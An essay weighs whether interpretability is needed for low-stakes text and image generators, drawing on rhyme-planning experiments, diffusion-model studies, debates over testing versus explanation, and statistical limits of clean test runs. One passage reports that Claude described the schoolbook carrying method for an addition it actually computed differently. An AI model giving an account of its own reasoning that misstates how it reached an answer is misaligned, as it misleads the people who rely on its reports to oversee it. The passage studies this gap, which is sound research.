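# Whether interpretability is needed for low-stakes uses of machine learning such as text and image generation

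## What interpretability, testing and low stakes mean for text and image generators

Interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a machine-learning model's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers have mostly argued for it in settings such as bail hearings and medical diagnosis, where a wrong output can do someone lasting harm. Whether anyone needs it for text and image generators is much less settled.

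Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a birthday poem for a friend and a picture to go with it. The poem's third line is weak and the cake in the picture has no candles, so the person asks for new versions, likes them better and sends them. Knowing how the model made them would not have helped, because the person could see everything they needed on the screen. Current products also make second attempts easy. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a user can change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details, or can start from a sketch.

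Looking at results and rejecting the bad ones is a small-scale form of testing, which means judging a model by its outputs alone, before release or in use. The stakes of a use are how much harm a wrong output can do, to whom, and whether anyone can undo it. For the poem, the stakes are about as low as they get, since a user who notices a bad rhyme loses a few seconds and can throw it away. But other people matter too. The company that trained the model is responsible for a great many poems, and strangers may come across the picture without knowing where it came from. How much understanding the model's workings could help any of them depends on what there is to examine inside it.

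### How a text generator writes the poem

A text generator produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the request, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the result is complete.

Most such models are transformers, a neural-network design that Schneider (2024) outlines in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a second step transforms the result. The model learns first by predicting the next word across very large amounts of text, and then from examples of instructions with good answers and from people's rankings of its replies.

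Activations are the numbers the network computes between taking in tokens and putting out probabilities. Each token has its own set at each layer. No programmer assigned these numbers a meaning, so a developer can build a model that rhymes without knowing how it does so.

Rhyme is one of the better-studied cases. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found activity corresponding to "rabbit" before the model began the second line, though they had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they subtracted that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they added activity for "green", it wrote one ending in "green", which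 didn't rhyme.

This understanding is real but partial. The full study is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). According to *Planning or Improvisation* (Jacopin, 2026), inserting a new word in this way worked in 70% of cases on a sample of 25 poems, but the researchers could find the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Jacopin then looked for the same mechanism in four much smaller open models and did not find it. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin takes this as a limit on where the finding holds and does not call it a refutation. However, *What's the plan* (2026) reports evidence of planning across 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so whether small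 models plan may depend on what one counts as a plan.

### How a diffusion model makes the picture

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, are diffusion models. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains the method. In training, developers add random noise to real pictures in small amounts until only noise remains, and the network learns to predict the noise in a noisy picture. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise the network predicts until a clean picture is left. A text encoder turns the request into numbers, and attention layers feed those numbers into the network at each step, which steers the result towards the description. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image and expands it at the end.

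The network runs afresh at every step, so each step produces its own activations, with separate values for different regions of the picture. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, recorded these activations in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which they ran for 50 steps per image. From the first step alone they could predict roughly where the objects in the request would end up, when the model's own estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. The predicted and actual regions overlapped with a score of about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. By the middle of the process the layout had mostly settled.

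Some image generators work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL·E, a diffusion model, with GPT-4o's image generation, which is autoregressive. This means it builds a picture part by part, with each part depending on the ones before, much as a text generator builds a sentence. Findings about denoising steps may not apply to models without them.

### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

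A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name. The activity for "rabbit" is one example. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes features for "rhymes with -ayed" that are active at the end of a couplet's first line. These activate similar features in the second line, which stay active until the model produces a rhyming word.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. *Where's the Plan* (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 more for testing. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had activations at the line break that predicted the rhyme clearly better than activations further along. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change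 the activations and watch the output, as Anthropic's researchers did with "rabbit".

A researcher using a probe must decide beforehand what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder removes that need. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list: x ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, where x is the set of activations, b is a constant, each f is a feature on the list, and almost all the weights z are zero. People still have to work out what each feature stands for, which Tinaz and colleagues did by checking which objects appeared in the parts of a picture where the feature was active.

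Most outsiders cannot do interpretability work on the most popular products because, as Schneider points out, the companies keep the internals of their commercial models closed. The work is also slow. In March 2025, Anthropic said that analyzing a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort and captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Three things people call transparency

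A demand that generators be "transparent" could mean any of this or something else. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven definitions, ranging from data collection to fairness, and complain that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other as a result. For generators, it is enough to distinguish between understanding how the model works, explaining one output, and disclosure.

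The distinction between understanding and explaining a model comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Understanding means knowing how the model works. In its strictest form, a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, which is hopeless for a large generator. A looser form requires only that each part have an intuitive meaning, and features are an attempt at that. An explanation after the fact provides further information drawn from the model, such as a verbal reason, a heat map or a list of similar cases. Lipton allows that such explanations can be useful without revealing the mechanism, but warns that they can be plausible and misleading.

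When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Its activations showed two parallel computations, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. The sum was right and the explanation was sensible, but it didn't describe how Claude had reached the answer. A chatbot's explanation of why it chose a particular rhyme for a birthday message deserves the same caution.

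Disclosure means telling people that AI made a piece of content, or how the developers built and tested a system. It doesn't require knowing how the system works internally. Article 50 of the AI Act (European Commission edition) requires providers of generators to mark synthetic text and images in a form that machines can detect, and organisations that publish deepfakes to label them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rules have applied since 2 August 2026, except that the marking duty for older systems applies from 2 December. Someone who sends a friend a generated birthday picture doesn't have to label it, because the Act doesn't cover purely personal use, but the provider of the generator must still mark it.

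Sources use these terms differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, ties transparency to "what happened", explainability to "how" and interpretability to "why", so its definition of interpretability covers much of what others call explanation. Lipton points out that the word "interpretability" is itself used for several aims: trust, the discovery of causes, confidence that a model will cope with new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. Some of these aims, such as discovering causes, don't apply to a generated poem. Confidence about new conditions still matters, but it is the concern of the company running the generator, which cannot foresee what future users will ask for.

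### Necessary, useful and required

People also confuse whether interpretability is necessary, whether it is useful, and whether governments should require it. It is necessary if some goal, such as offering a poem generator that does no serious harm, can't be achieved without it. It is useful if it brings someone closer to a goal than tools that take less work do, by enough to justify the effort. Whether a government should require it depends on whether an inspector could check compliance and whether the harm prevented would justify the burden.

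Interpretability could be useful for text generation without being necessary. Suppose that steering, which means changing an output by altering the model's activations, produced better verse than a carefully worded request. Poets would then benefit from interpretability, but they wouldn't need it, because they could always ask for another draft. Similarly, even if a company can release a harmless poem generator without examining its internals, examining them might have helped the company build a better one.

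Articles 50 and 86 of the EU's AI Act set rules for AI without requiring anyone to understand a model's internals. Article 50 requires disclosure for generated content. Article 86, in the European Commission's edition, gives people a right to an explanation when someone makes a decision about them based on certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

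### Why the debate began with decisions about people

The arguments for interpretability that Lipton surveyed concerned models that sort or score cases, such as predicting who will reoffend, who will repay a loan or which applicant to hire. He argued that people demand interpretability when a model's test score doesn't capture the real-world harm its mistakes cause. One model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed treatment, it would have directed care away from the patients whom the extra treatment had been saving.

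The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people refused credit, insurance or housing cannot challenge an unfair decision if they cannot find out why it was made. These arguments apply only weakly to a birthday poem. In an influential early account of interpretability, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim wrote that systems whose errors have no significant consequences do not need it.

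Generators also produce more to explain than classifiers do. Schneider notes that a yes-or-no classifier outputs one bit, while an image can contain millions. A reader can ask why a generated poem is cheerful, why it has four stanzas or why it mentions a rabbit, and each question may have a different answer. A complete explanation would be far longer than the poem, so someone has to choose which aspects are worth explaining.

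There is also no single right answer to check the output against. A lender can count how often a model was wrong because each borrower either repays or defaults, but poems have no comparable outcome. Schneider concludes that generators increase the need for understanding, since automatic tests will miss things. That is a reasonable worry for a developer with millions of outputs to judge, though explanations are just as hard to check when there is no agreed answer. The worry is weaker for someone reading one poem, who can see at a glance that a line does not scan, whereas a defendant cannot tell from a high risk score whether it is mistaken. But the reader has this advantage only when the faults are visible, and a line that says the friend was born in the year of the first moon landing scans equally well whether or not it is true.

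## The view that low stakes remove the need for interpretability

The idea that harmless mistakes need no explanation is older than today's text and image generators. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave it its standard form in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, a paper mostly about how to define and measure interpretability. They consider an explanation unnecessary if either unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real applications, so that they trust it even though it isn't perfect.

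Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, but they don't say which are exempt because errors do little harm and which because the system has a good track record. Ad servers qualify on the first ground, since showing shoes to someone who wanted a tent wastes only a moment of their attention. Postal sorting qualifies on both grounds, since a misrouted letter usually just arrives late and machines have been reading addresses for decades. Collision avoidance can qualify only through its track record, because an error could kill everyone on two aircraft.

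It is hard to establish a track record of that kind for generators, because developers keep replacing their chatbots and users keep asking for new things, whereas a postcode reader does the same narrow job for years. Some people hold the separate view that enough testing makes up for this. Those who argue that poems and pictures need no explaining because little is at stake can only point to how minor the consequences are.

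The consequences of a model's errors depend on how people use it. A textbook chapter, *Importance of Interpretability*, gives the example of Mike, who builds a model to guess where his friends will go on holiday. If it is wrong, he is slightly embarrassed, and it doesn't matter that he can't explain its guesses. If he starts a business using the same model, errors could cost money, and the model might work worse for some groups of people because it learned racial biases. Similarly, a text generator might not need to be interpretable when it writes birthday poems, but need to be when someone asks it about a drug dose.

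### Advocates of interpretability who limit their case

Some support for this view comes from people who argue strongly for interpretability in high-stakes uses. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants courts and hospitals to replace opaque models with ones that people can follow. She cites a list of three rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs. But she says her argument applies mainly to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, which she considers the two main reasons to require an interpretable or explainable model. To show how little an explanation can convey, she uses heat maps of a dog photograph that look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". She adds that labelling such a picture is a low-stakes decision,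 unlike the ones for which people need explanations.

The rule she suggests for governments is also limited to certain high-stakes decisions. It would forbid a black box for those decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, and she warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. She also accepts that interpretable models take more expert time and computation. She thinks this is worth it to avoid a flawed model when the stakes are high, which suggests that it may not be worth it when they are low.

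Generators also have no obvious interpretable replacement, since nobody has a short list of rules that can produce an image. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) report that most methods perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, but that a neural network may be the right choice for raw data such as the pixels of an image.

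However, troubleshooting is a reason for interpretability whatever the stakes. If a picture generator keeps leaving the candles off birthday cakes, its developer needs to find the fault and so, on Rudin's account, has a reason to want an interpretable model even though no one is hurt. Her restriction therefore gives more support to the claim that the generator's users don't need interpretability than to the claim that its developer doesn't.

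Official guidance is more cautious than Doshi-Velez and Kim. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, which advises British public bodies on behalf of the Alan Turing Institute, Leslie (2019) tells project teams to start from the context and potential impact of their system. He contrasts software that sorts handwritten staff feedback forms with software that sorts safety risks at a checkpoint. Low-stakes models, he writes, will likely have less need for extensive interpretability resources. He counts a model as low-stakes if it is not safety-critical, doesn't directly affect people's lives, and doesn't process potentially sensitive social and demographic data.

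This claim is about how much effort to spend on interpretability, and it allows for some. The condition about data is also harder for a generator to meet than it seems. A postal sorter reads only addresses, but someone who wants a cheerful poem for a friend recovering from cancer will probably type in the diagnosis. Leslie adds that every AI project has some social impact, if only because it diverts money and talent from other uses. The same reasoning counts against spending money and talent on interpretability where it does little good.

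Later writers continue to emphasize decisions about people. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) states that only some domains require explainability, and that these involve critical decisions, for example about human lives or a lot of money. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, still regard opacity as an especially serious problem in criminal justice, health care and finance. But agreement about where explanations matter most is weaker evidence about where they don't matter at all. The survey also covers only models that learn to predict known answers, which excludes most of what people ask text and image generators to do.

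### Robbins on decisions that need no reasons

The philosopher Robbins (2019) gives the fullest defence of the low-stakes view in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. Microsoft, Google and various public bodies had adopted principles that AI should be explicable. Robbins replies that whether a decision needs explaining depends on the decision and the harm it might do, whoever or whatever makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. He thinks it is as odd to demand that all AI be explicable as it would be to demand it of all children.

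He argues against requiring explanations, though he accepts that they can be useful, for example to a chess player who wants to learn from a program's moves. He denies that using an unexplained move wrongs anybody. He agrees with Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for systems whose errors have only minor consequences, and he gives a moral reason for it that they leave out.

Robbins also considers a machine that makes a modern painting and can explain every brushstroke. People use an explanation to accept or reject a decision, he says, so they need to know which considerations would justify it. A loan officer knows that an applicant's debts are a good reason for refusal and that their race is not. There is no agreed list of good reasons for a brushstroke, so a viewer couldn't use the explanation to reject one. Robbins concedes that a painter might still learn something from the explanation.

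This argument works well against the demand that an image generator justify its pictures. It is weaker against trying to understand how the generator works, which people may want to do for other purposes. For example, a developer can investigate why candles keep vanishing from the pictures without asking whether the pictures are justified.

Robbins is less convincing on how to tell that a use is low-risk. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He cites an accuracy of 93%, against 73% for human operators, and says the software cannot cause harm because a patient whose case it misses is no worse off than without it. In a footnote he reports a colleague's worry that operators might come to assume there is no heart attack unless the software flags one. The software could then make them miss cases they would otherwise have caught. Robbins says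 it would be incredibly difficult to establish that an algorithm carries no risk of harm, and he asks for an agreed standard of acceptable risk instead.

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) extends the view to generators. He points out that a text can succeed in many ways, from documenting a piece of software to making someone fall in love, and argues that if it serves the user's purpose, the considerations that led to it are irrelevant. He does say that people must verify the assertions in a generated text. In his view, doing so doesn't establish that the text as a whole is "correct", because a text isn't the kind of thing that is correct or incorrect.

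His paper considers only methods that explain a single output after the fact, usually by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. It does not address whether probes or steering would be useful. The reservation about assertions also limits the view considerably, because many generated texts contain them.

### The arithmetic of cheap errors

The low-stakes view also has an economic version, which is a condition for using a model that nobody understands:

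p × C < (1 − p) × V

Here p is the chance that an output is bad, C is the cost of a bad output, and V is the value of a good one. Advertising is the usual example. The seller loses almost nothing by showing an unwanted advert and may gain a sale, so a system that is wrong most of the time can still be profitable.

An illustrator might generate 20 images for a magazine page, spend five seconds rejecting each of 19, and keep one that saves an hour of drawing. The rejects take 95 seconds in total, so the illustrator still saves more than 58 minutes. An hour is as long as it takes to reject 720 images, so the generator would be worth using as long as more than one image in 721 was good enough to keep.

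The example also shows a limit on how much interpretability could help the illustrator. If a perfect understanding of the model made the very first image usable, the illustrator would save only the 95 seconds that the rejects took, since the page needs one picture. Any method that took two minutes to apply would waste time, even if it never failed. This is the best argument for the low-stakes view, and it doesn't depend on interpretability being immature or unreliable. Interpretability could be worth more if understanding the model produced a picture that no number of fresh attempts would yield, but that is a claim about control and needs its own evidence.

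### Who notices the error, and who pays for it

The illustrator's calculation gives such a good result because it assumes that the illustrator can see at a glance which images are bad and is the one who bears the consequences of them.

A writer might ask a text generator for a page about a local museum. The draft saves an hour, but one draft in twenty gives a wrong opening time, and the writer doesn't notice. The same condition requires 0.05 × C to be less than 0.95 × 3,600 seconds, so using the drafts unchecked is worthwhile only if people lose less than 19 hours in total to a wrong opening time. Twenty families who each waste an hour on the trip would exceed that limit.

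The writer also can't do this calculation. The illustrator knows from looking at the images that 19 out of 20 were bad. A writer who has never noticed a wrong opening time will put the chance of one near zero, because the text reads just as fluently when the time is wrong. The condition is still arithmetically true, but the writer can't estimate p without checking facts that the generator was supposed to save them from looking up.

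The writer saves an hour, but the families bear the consequences of the error. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), which examines when society and the law demand explanations, treats this difference as decisive. Explanations take time and effort to produce, and social norms generally don't compel one for a decision that affects only the person who made it. An obligation can arise only once the decision has affected somebody else. By this standard, the illustrator generally owes no explanation for the rejected images, but the museum page could require one because it affects the families. Rudin criticizes a similar arrangement in criminal justice, where a prisoner may serve years because of a mistake in a risk score while the company that sold the score is unaffected. A misprinted opening time is trivial by comparison, but in both cases the party that gains from the model has little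 reason to protect the people harmed by its errors.

None of this shows that the writer needs interpretability. The writer could fix the problem with a minute on the museum's website, and the draft would still have saved 59 minutes. An account of the model's activations wouldn't help the families either. According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, society doesn't demand an explanation unless someone can act on it, for instance by assigning blame and paying compensation, and here the useful actions are a correction and perhaps an apology. The low-stakes view holds for claims that are quick to check, but it is harder to defend for claims that take longer to check than to write, or that the writer can't check.

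### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim's own paper contains a further difficulty for this view. After saying when explanations are unnecessary, they attribute the need for them to incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of a task leaves out some of the goals or dangers that people care about. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and allow for it, but nobody can calculate the effect of a goal that the designers never wrote down.

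They describe several ways in which this happens:

- A complex system may have too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to list the ones that would be unacceptable.
- Designers may optimise a stand-in for what they want, as when a clinical system aims at controlling cholesterol and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- A bias may come to light only afterwards, as it did when researchers found that word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, had absorbed gender stereotypes from their training text.

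Open-ended writing is harder to specify completely than postal sorting. A postal sorter has a short list of possible answers, and each envelope has a right one. Nobody who asks for a birthday poem could list everything that would make one unwelcome. The model is trained on the next word and on people's rankings, which are only proxies for whether a particular friend will like the poem. If incomplete specification creates the need for interpretability, open-ended writing should need it far more than postal sorting does.

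The natural reply is that incompleteness matters only if its consequences do. A user might request a poem for a friend without mentioning that the friend has just been divorced, and the poem might contain a joke about marriage. The user sees the joke and deletes it. On this reading, Doshi-Velez and Kim's two passages are consistent, because an explanation is necessary only when the task is incompletely specified and the omissions could do significant harm. They also say that explanations are only one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. In this case, the user can find them by reading the poem.

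For one person with one known purpose, this reply seems right. It is weaker for a company that offers the generator to everybody, because the company has to know that the consequences are small, and an incomplete specification leaves out possible harms. A team that had only birthdays in mind might never consider that a teenager could ask for a funny poem about a classmate and post it to the whole school. The team would then be judging its product low-stakes from a list of expected uses that omitted this one. The company could find such omissions in several ways, most of which don't involve looking inside the model, but it can't use the low-stakes exemption as a reason not to look. Harm that is small in each case may also add up over many users.

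### Even the standard examples have someone asking

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, argues that some people want explanations of each of the three systems Doshi-Velez and Kim exempted. Many people want to be asked for consent before they see targeted advertising, and want to know how the profiling behind it works. Engineers may need explanations of a postal sorter to debug it or find security risks. An aviation company wants explanations of its collision avoidance system because it has to stay in control of every situation the system might encounter. The textbook objects that the original list doesn't consider who would receive the explanation. Almost every system has some group that wants to know how it works, even when most people don't, as with the post office's system for reading envelopes.

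The objection is milder than it first appears, because *Trustworthy Machine Learning* goes on to call the reasoning behind both exemptions sound. People can also want an explanation without needing one, and an advertiser can meet some of these demands, such as the demand for consent, without interpretability.

The objection does show that nobody can settle whether a system is exempt by looking only at its user. The same textbook gives an example from image generation, where someone might want to know which earlier art led DALL-E to produce a certain picture and which artists deserve credit for it. The illustrator who kept one image in twenty may never wonder about this, but an artist who recognises their own style on the magazine page has a reason to ask, whether or not the picture contains a mistake.

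## The view that testing is enough

Someone can accept that a generator's mistakes do harm and still see no reason to look inside it. On this view, people should base their trust in a model on its measured behavior. If a chatbot has given the right opening times in thousands of checks, a family has good grounds for believing the next answer, and studying the model's activations would add little. The same reasoning applies to questions about drug doses, but those need more checks.

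### The 2017 debate

Two prominent researchers debated this view in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) was part of a symposium whose organisers favoured interpretability. Their announcement, NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives self-driving cars as an example where black-box models are inadequate, because engineers need to understand rare but serious mistakes. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, took the other side.

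The fullest second-hand account of the debate is a comment on a statistics blog by a reader who had checked what LeCun said. According to this reader, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what matters. He compared models with medicines, which are tested in stages, starting with animals, and noted that people took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, replied that faults in the testing show up only when people can read the model. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful. An earlier summary on Twitter had made him sound much more casual about deaths in drug trials, so neither account is a reliable guide to his exact words. An attendee's post, *My NIPS write up*, links to a video of the debate.

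LeCun has since made the same case in a conversation with the cardiologist Eric Topol. *AI in Healthcare*, a post by Nabla, a company that sells AI to doctors, quotes him as saying that the answer is testing and clinical trials, "more than explainability". He added that demands for explanation are mostly a sociological matter of what people will accept.

The statistician who wrote the blog thought the answer depends on what it takes to get new data. When each new case means spending money or losing lives, people need to be able to check whether a model's predictions make sense, but they don't need to when data is free and unlimited, as in the board game Go. Generators fall between the two, since a developer can produce a million poems cheaply but has to pay someone to judge them.

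### The pneumonia model

Caruana's example came from a study in the mid-1990s. Hospitals wanted to admit the pneumonia patients most likely to die and treat the others at home, so researchers trained several kinds of model to predict the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks did best. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

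Another, less accurate method in the study produced rules that people could read. One rule was the pattern Lipton described, in which a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so using the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered them.

The researchers never saw this rule in the neural network, but they inferred that it must have learned the rule too. They knew several ways to fix the problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the network anyway because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and done well, in which case the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma rule, but they could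 find the weight on asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients of whom 1,542 had died, and fitted a model of the form

risk score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age, and each single-factor f is a curve a doctor can inspect and redraw. A few other terms combine two factors. On 4,352 patients held back for testing, this model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, an opaque method, at 0.846. The model again showed the asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason.

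An accuracy test on the held-back patients would not have exposed the fault, because they had received the same care as everyone else. A model that had learned the asthma rule would score better than one that hadn't. Researchers would have had to send people with asthma home to find the error by counting deaths. This is why Caruana (2017) says in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, isn't safe to use until an expert can understand and edit it.

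However, the case doesn't prove that someone had to read the model. A tester could have taken a patient's record, switched asthma from "no" to "yes", and watched the predicted risk fall. That requires only the model's outputs, and with 46 facts per patient, the tester could have tried changing every one. The same method is much less thorough for a text generator, because nobody can list all the ways two requests for a poem might differ. But testing a generator is much safer than testing a hospital model, since a developer can throw a bad poem away before anyone reads it.

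### Medicines that nobody understood

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew a different lesson from the pneumonia case. In his view, the network correctly predicted who dies when everyone gets the usual care, which was the question its data could answer. The error would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. He concludes that people should work out which decisions a dataset can support, test the model on those decisions, and use it for nothing else. Caruana partly agrees, since he says the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer. They differ over how people would notice that a model is unsuited to a decision. Caruana thinks medical data is too complicated to understand fully in advance, and in this case the researchers noticed the problem because they read a rule.

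London's wider argument starts from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. But plausible explanations have misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but when researchers gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, more of them developed it and died than in the comparison group.

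London infers that careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation when knowledge of causes is patchy. He considers it dangerous to prefer a less accurate model just because it is simpler, since the lost accuracy leads to missed diagnoses. The argument still has supporters, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes a version in which black-box models are no more opaque than the minds of the doctors whom patients already trust.

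Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, makes a similar comparison in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He says doctors routinely prescribe 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work, because randomised trials have shown that they help. He also compares models to weather forecasts, which people use without asking how the forecaster arrived at them. But he thinks the law should require a causal explanation when an automated system refuses someone bail, a loan, a job or housing, to make sure the decision is fair.

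Shah adds that explanations can make people worse at spotting errors. In an experiment by Microsoft Research, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments after seeing a model's prediction. Some also saw how the model had calculated it. When an apartment was unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, those who had seen the calculation were more likely to follow a bad prediction. This result is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot's users would benefit from an explanation next to each answer. It is weaker evidence about developers, who would study a model to find its faults rather than to decide whether to accept one prediction.

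The comparison with medicine supports the testing view less well for generators than for diagnosis. London wants regulators to limit each model to tasks on which someone has validated it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials against current practice and regular audits afterwards. A company could do all this for a program that only writes birthday poems, but a general-purpose chatbot has no list of approved uses, and the same user may ask it for a poem and a drug dose. The weather comparison also fits generators less well, because everyone finds out the next day whether it rained, while a reader may never learn that a date in a generated text was wrong.

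London's main objection to interpretability also mostly does not apply to generators. He worries about giving up accuracy for a simpler model, but developers of generators have no simpler model to switch to. Training a probe on an existing generator doesn't change its outputs, though it takes time that researchers might have spent on more testing.

### Other ways to reach the same ends

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, extends the case beyond medicine. She argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as making sure a decision is justified or doesn't discriminate, and that they can often reach that goal by other means. In her view, they overlook other solutions when they treat interpretability as the problem rather than as one possible solution. She also argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms.

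In a summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) explains her distinction between causes and justifications. Someone who asks a person to defend an answer doesn't want to hear which of that person's neurons fired. Similarly, a full account of how a neural network gets from input to output might not provide any reason to accept the output.

Users of generators can prevent some bad outputs without interpretability. A museum can have software check the opening times in every draft against its official timetable, and a company can filter out insulting poems. Neither needs to know how the model chose its words, and both can measure how well their method works.

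But developers often do want to know what causes a behavior, such as an image model repeatedly leaving the candles off birthday cakes. Krishnan's complaint about vagueness also applies less to specific experiments, such as the one in which Anthropic researchers removed a model's internal activity for "rabbit" and the rhyme changed. If interpretability is one means among several, it has to be compared with the others on cost and results, and it may be the best choice for some tasks. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan as saying that her own paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

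### How much a clean test shows

If measured behaviour is what justifies trust, it matters how much measurement is enough. Suppose a developer checks n outputs and finds no failures. If each output fails independently with probability p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new procedure. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and give it for n above 30.

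After 10,000 clean outputs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. For a service that produces 100 million outputs a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, or ten failures a day, takes about 30 million clean outputs. At ten seconds per output, one person could read 10,000 in 28 hours, but 30 million would take about 40 years of full-time work.

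The smaller test is enough for many purposes. It would give the writer of the museum page the missing estimate of how often drafts are wrong. If the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, a draft that saves an hour is worth using unchecked as long as a wrong one wastes less than about 3,300 hours of people's time in total. The true rate may also be much lower than this limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic and that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism.

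Developers can have a second model check the outputs, which makes 30 million checks practical. But if the checker catches a fraction s of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(s × n), so a checker that misses half of them doubles the number of clean outputs required. If it never detects some kind of failure, such as a false date that looks plausible, no number of clean outputs can put an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

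The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. If a developer generates 100 poems from each of 100 requests, and failures depend entirely on the request, the test amounts to 100 trials and the limit is 3% rather than 0.03%. Users may start asking for things no tester tried, and some will deliberately look for requests that make the model fail. A new version of the model may behave differently from the one that passed. The pneumonia network would also have failed in later use, because its test patients had all received care that some future patients would not.

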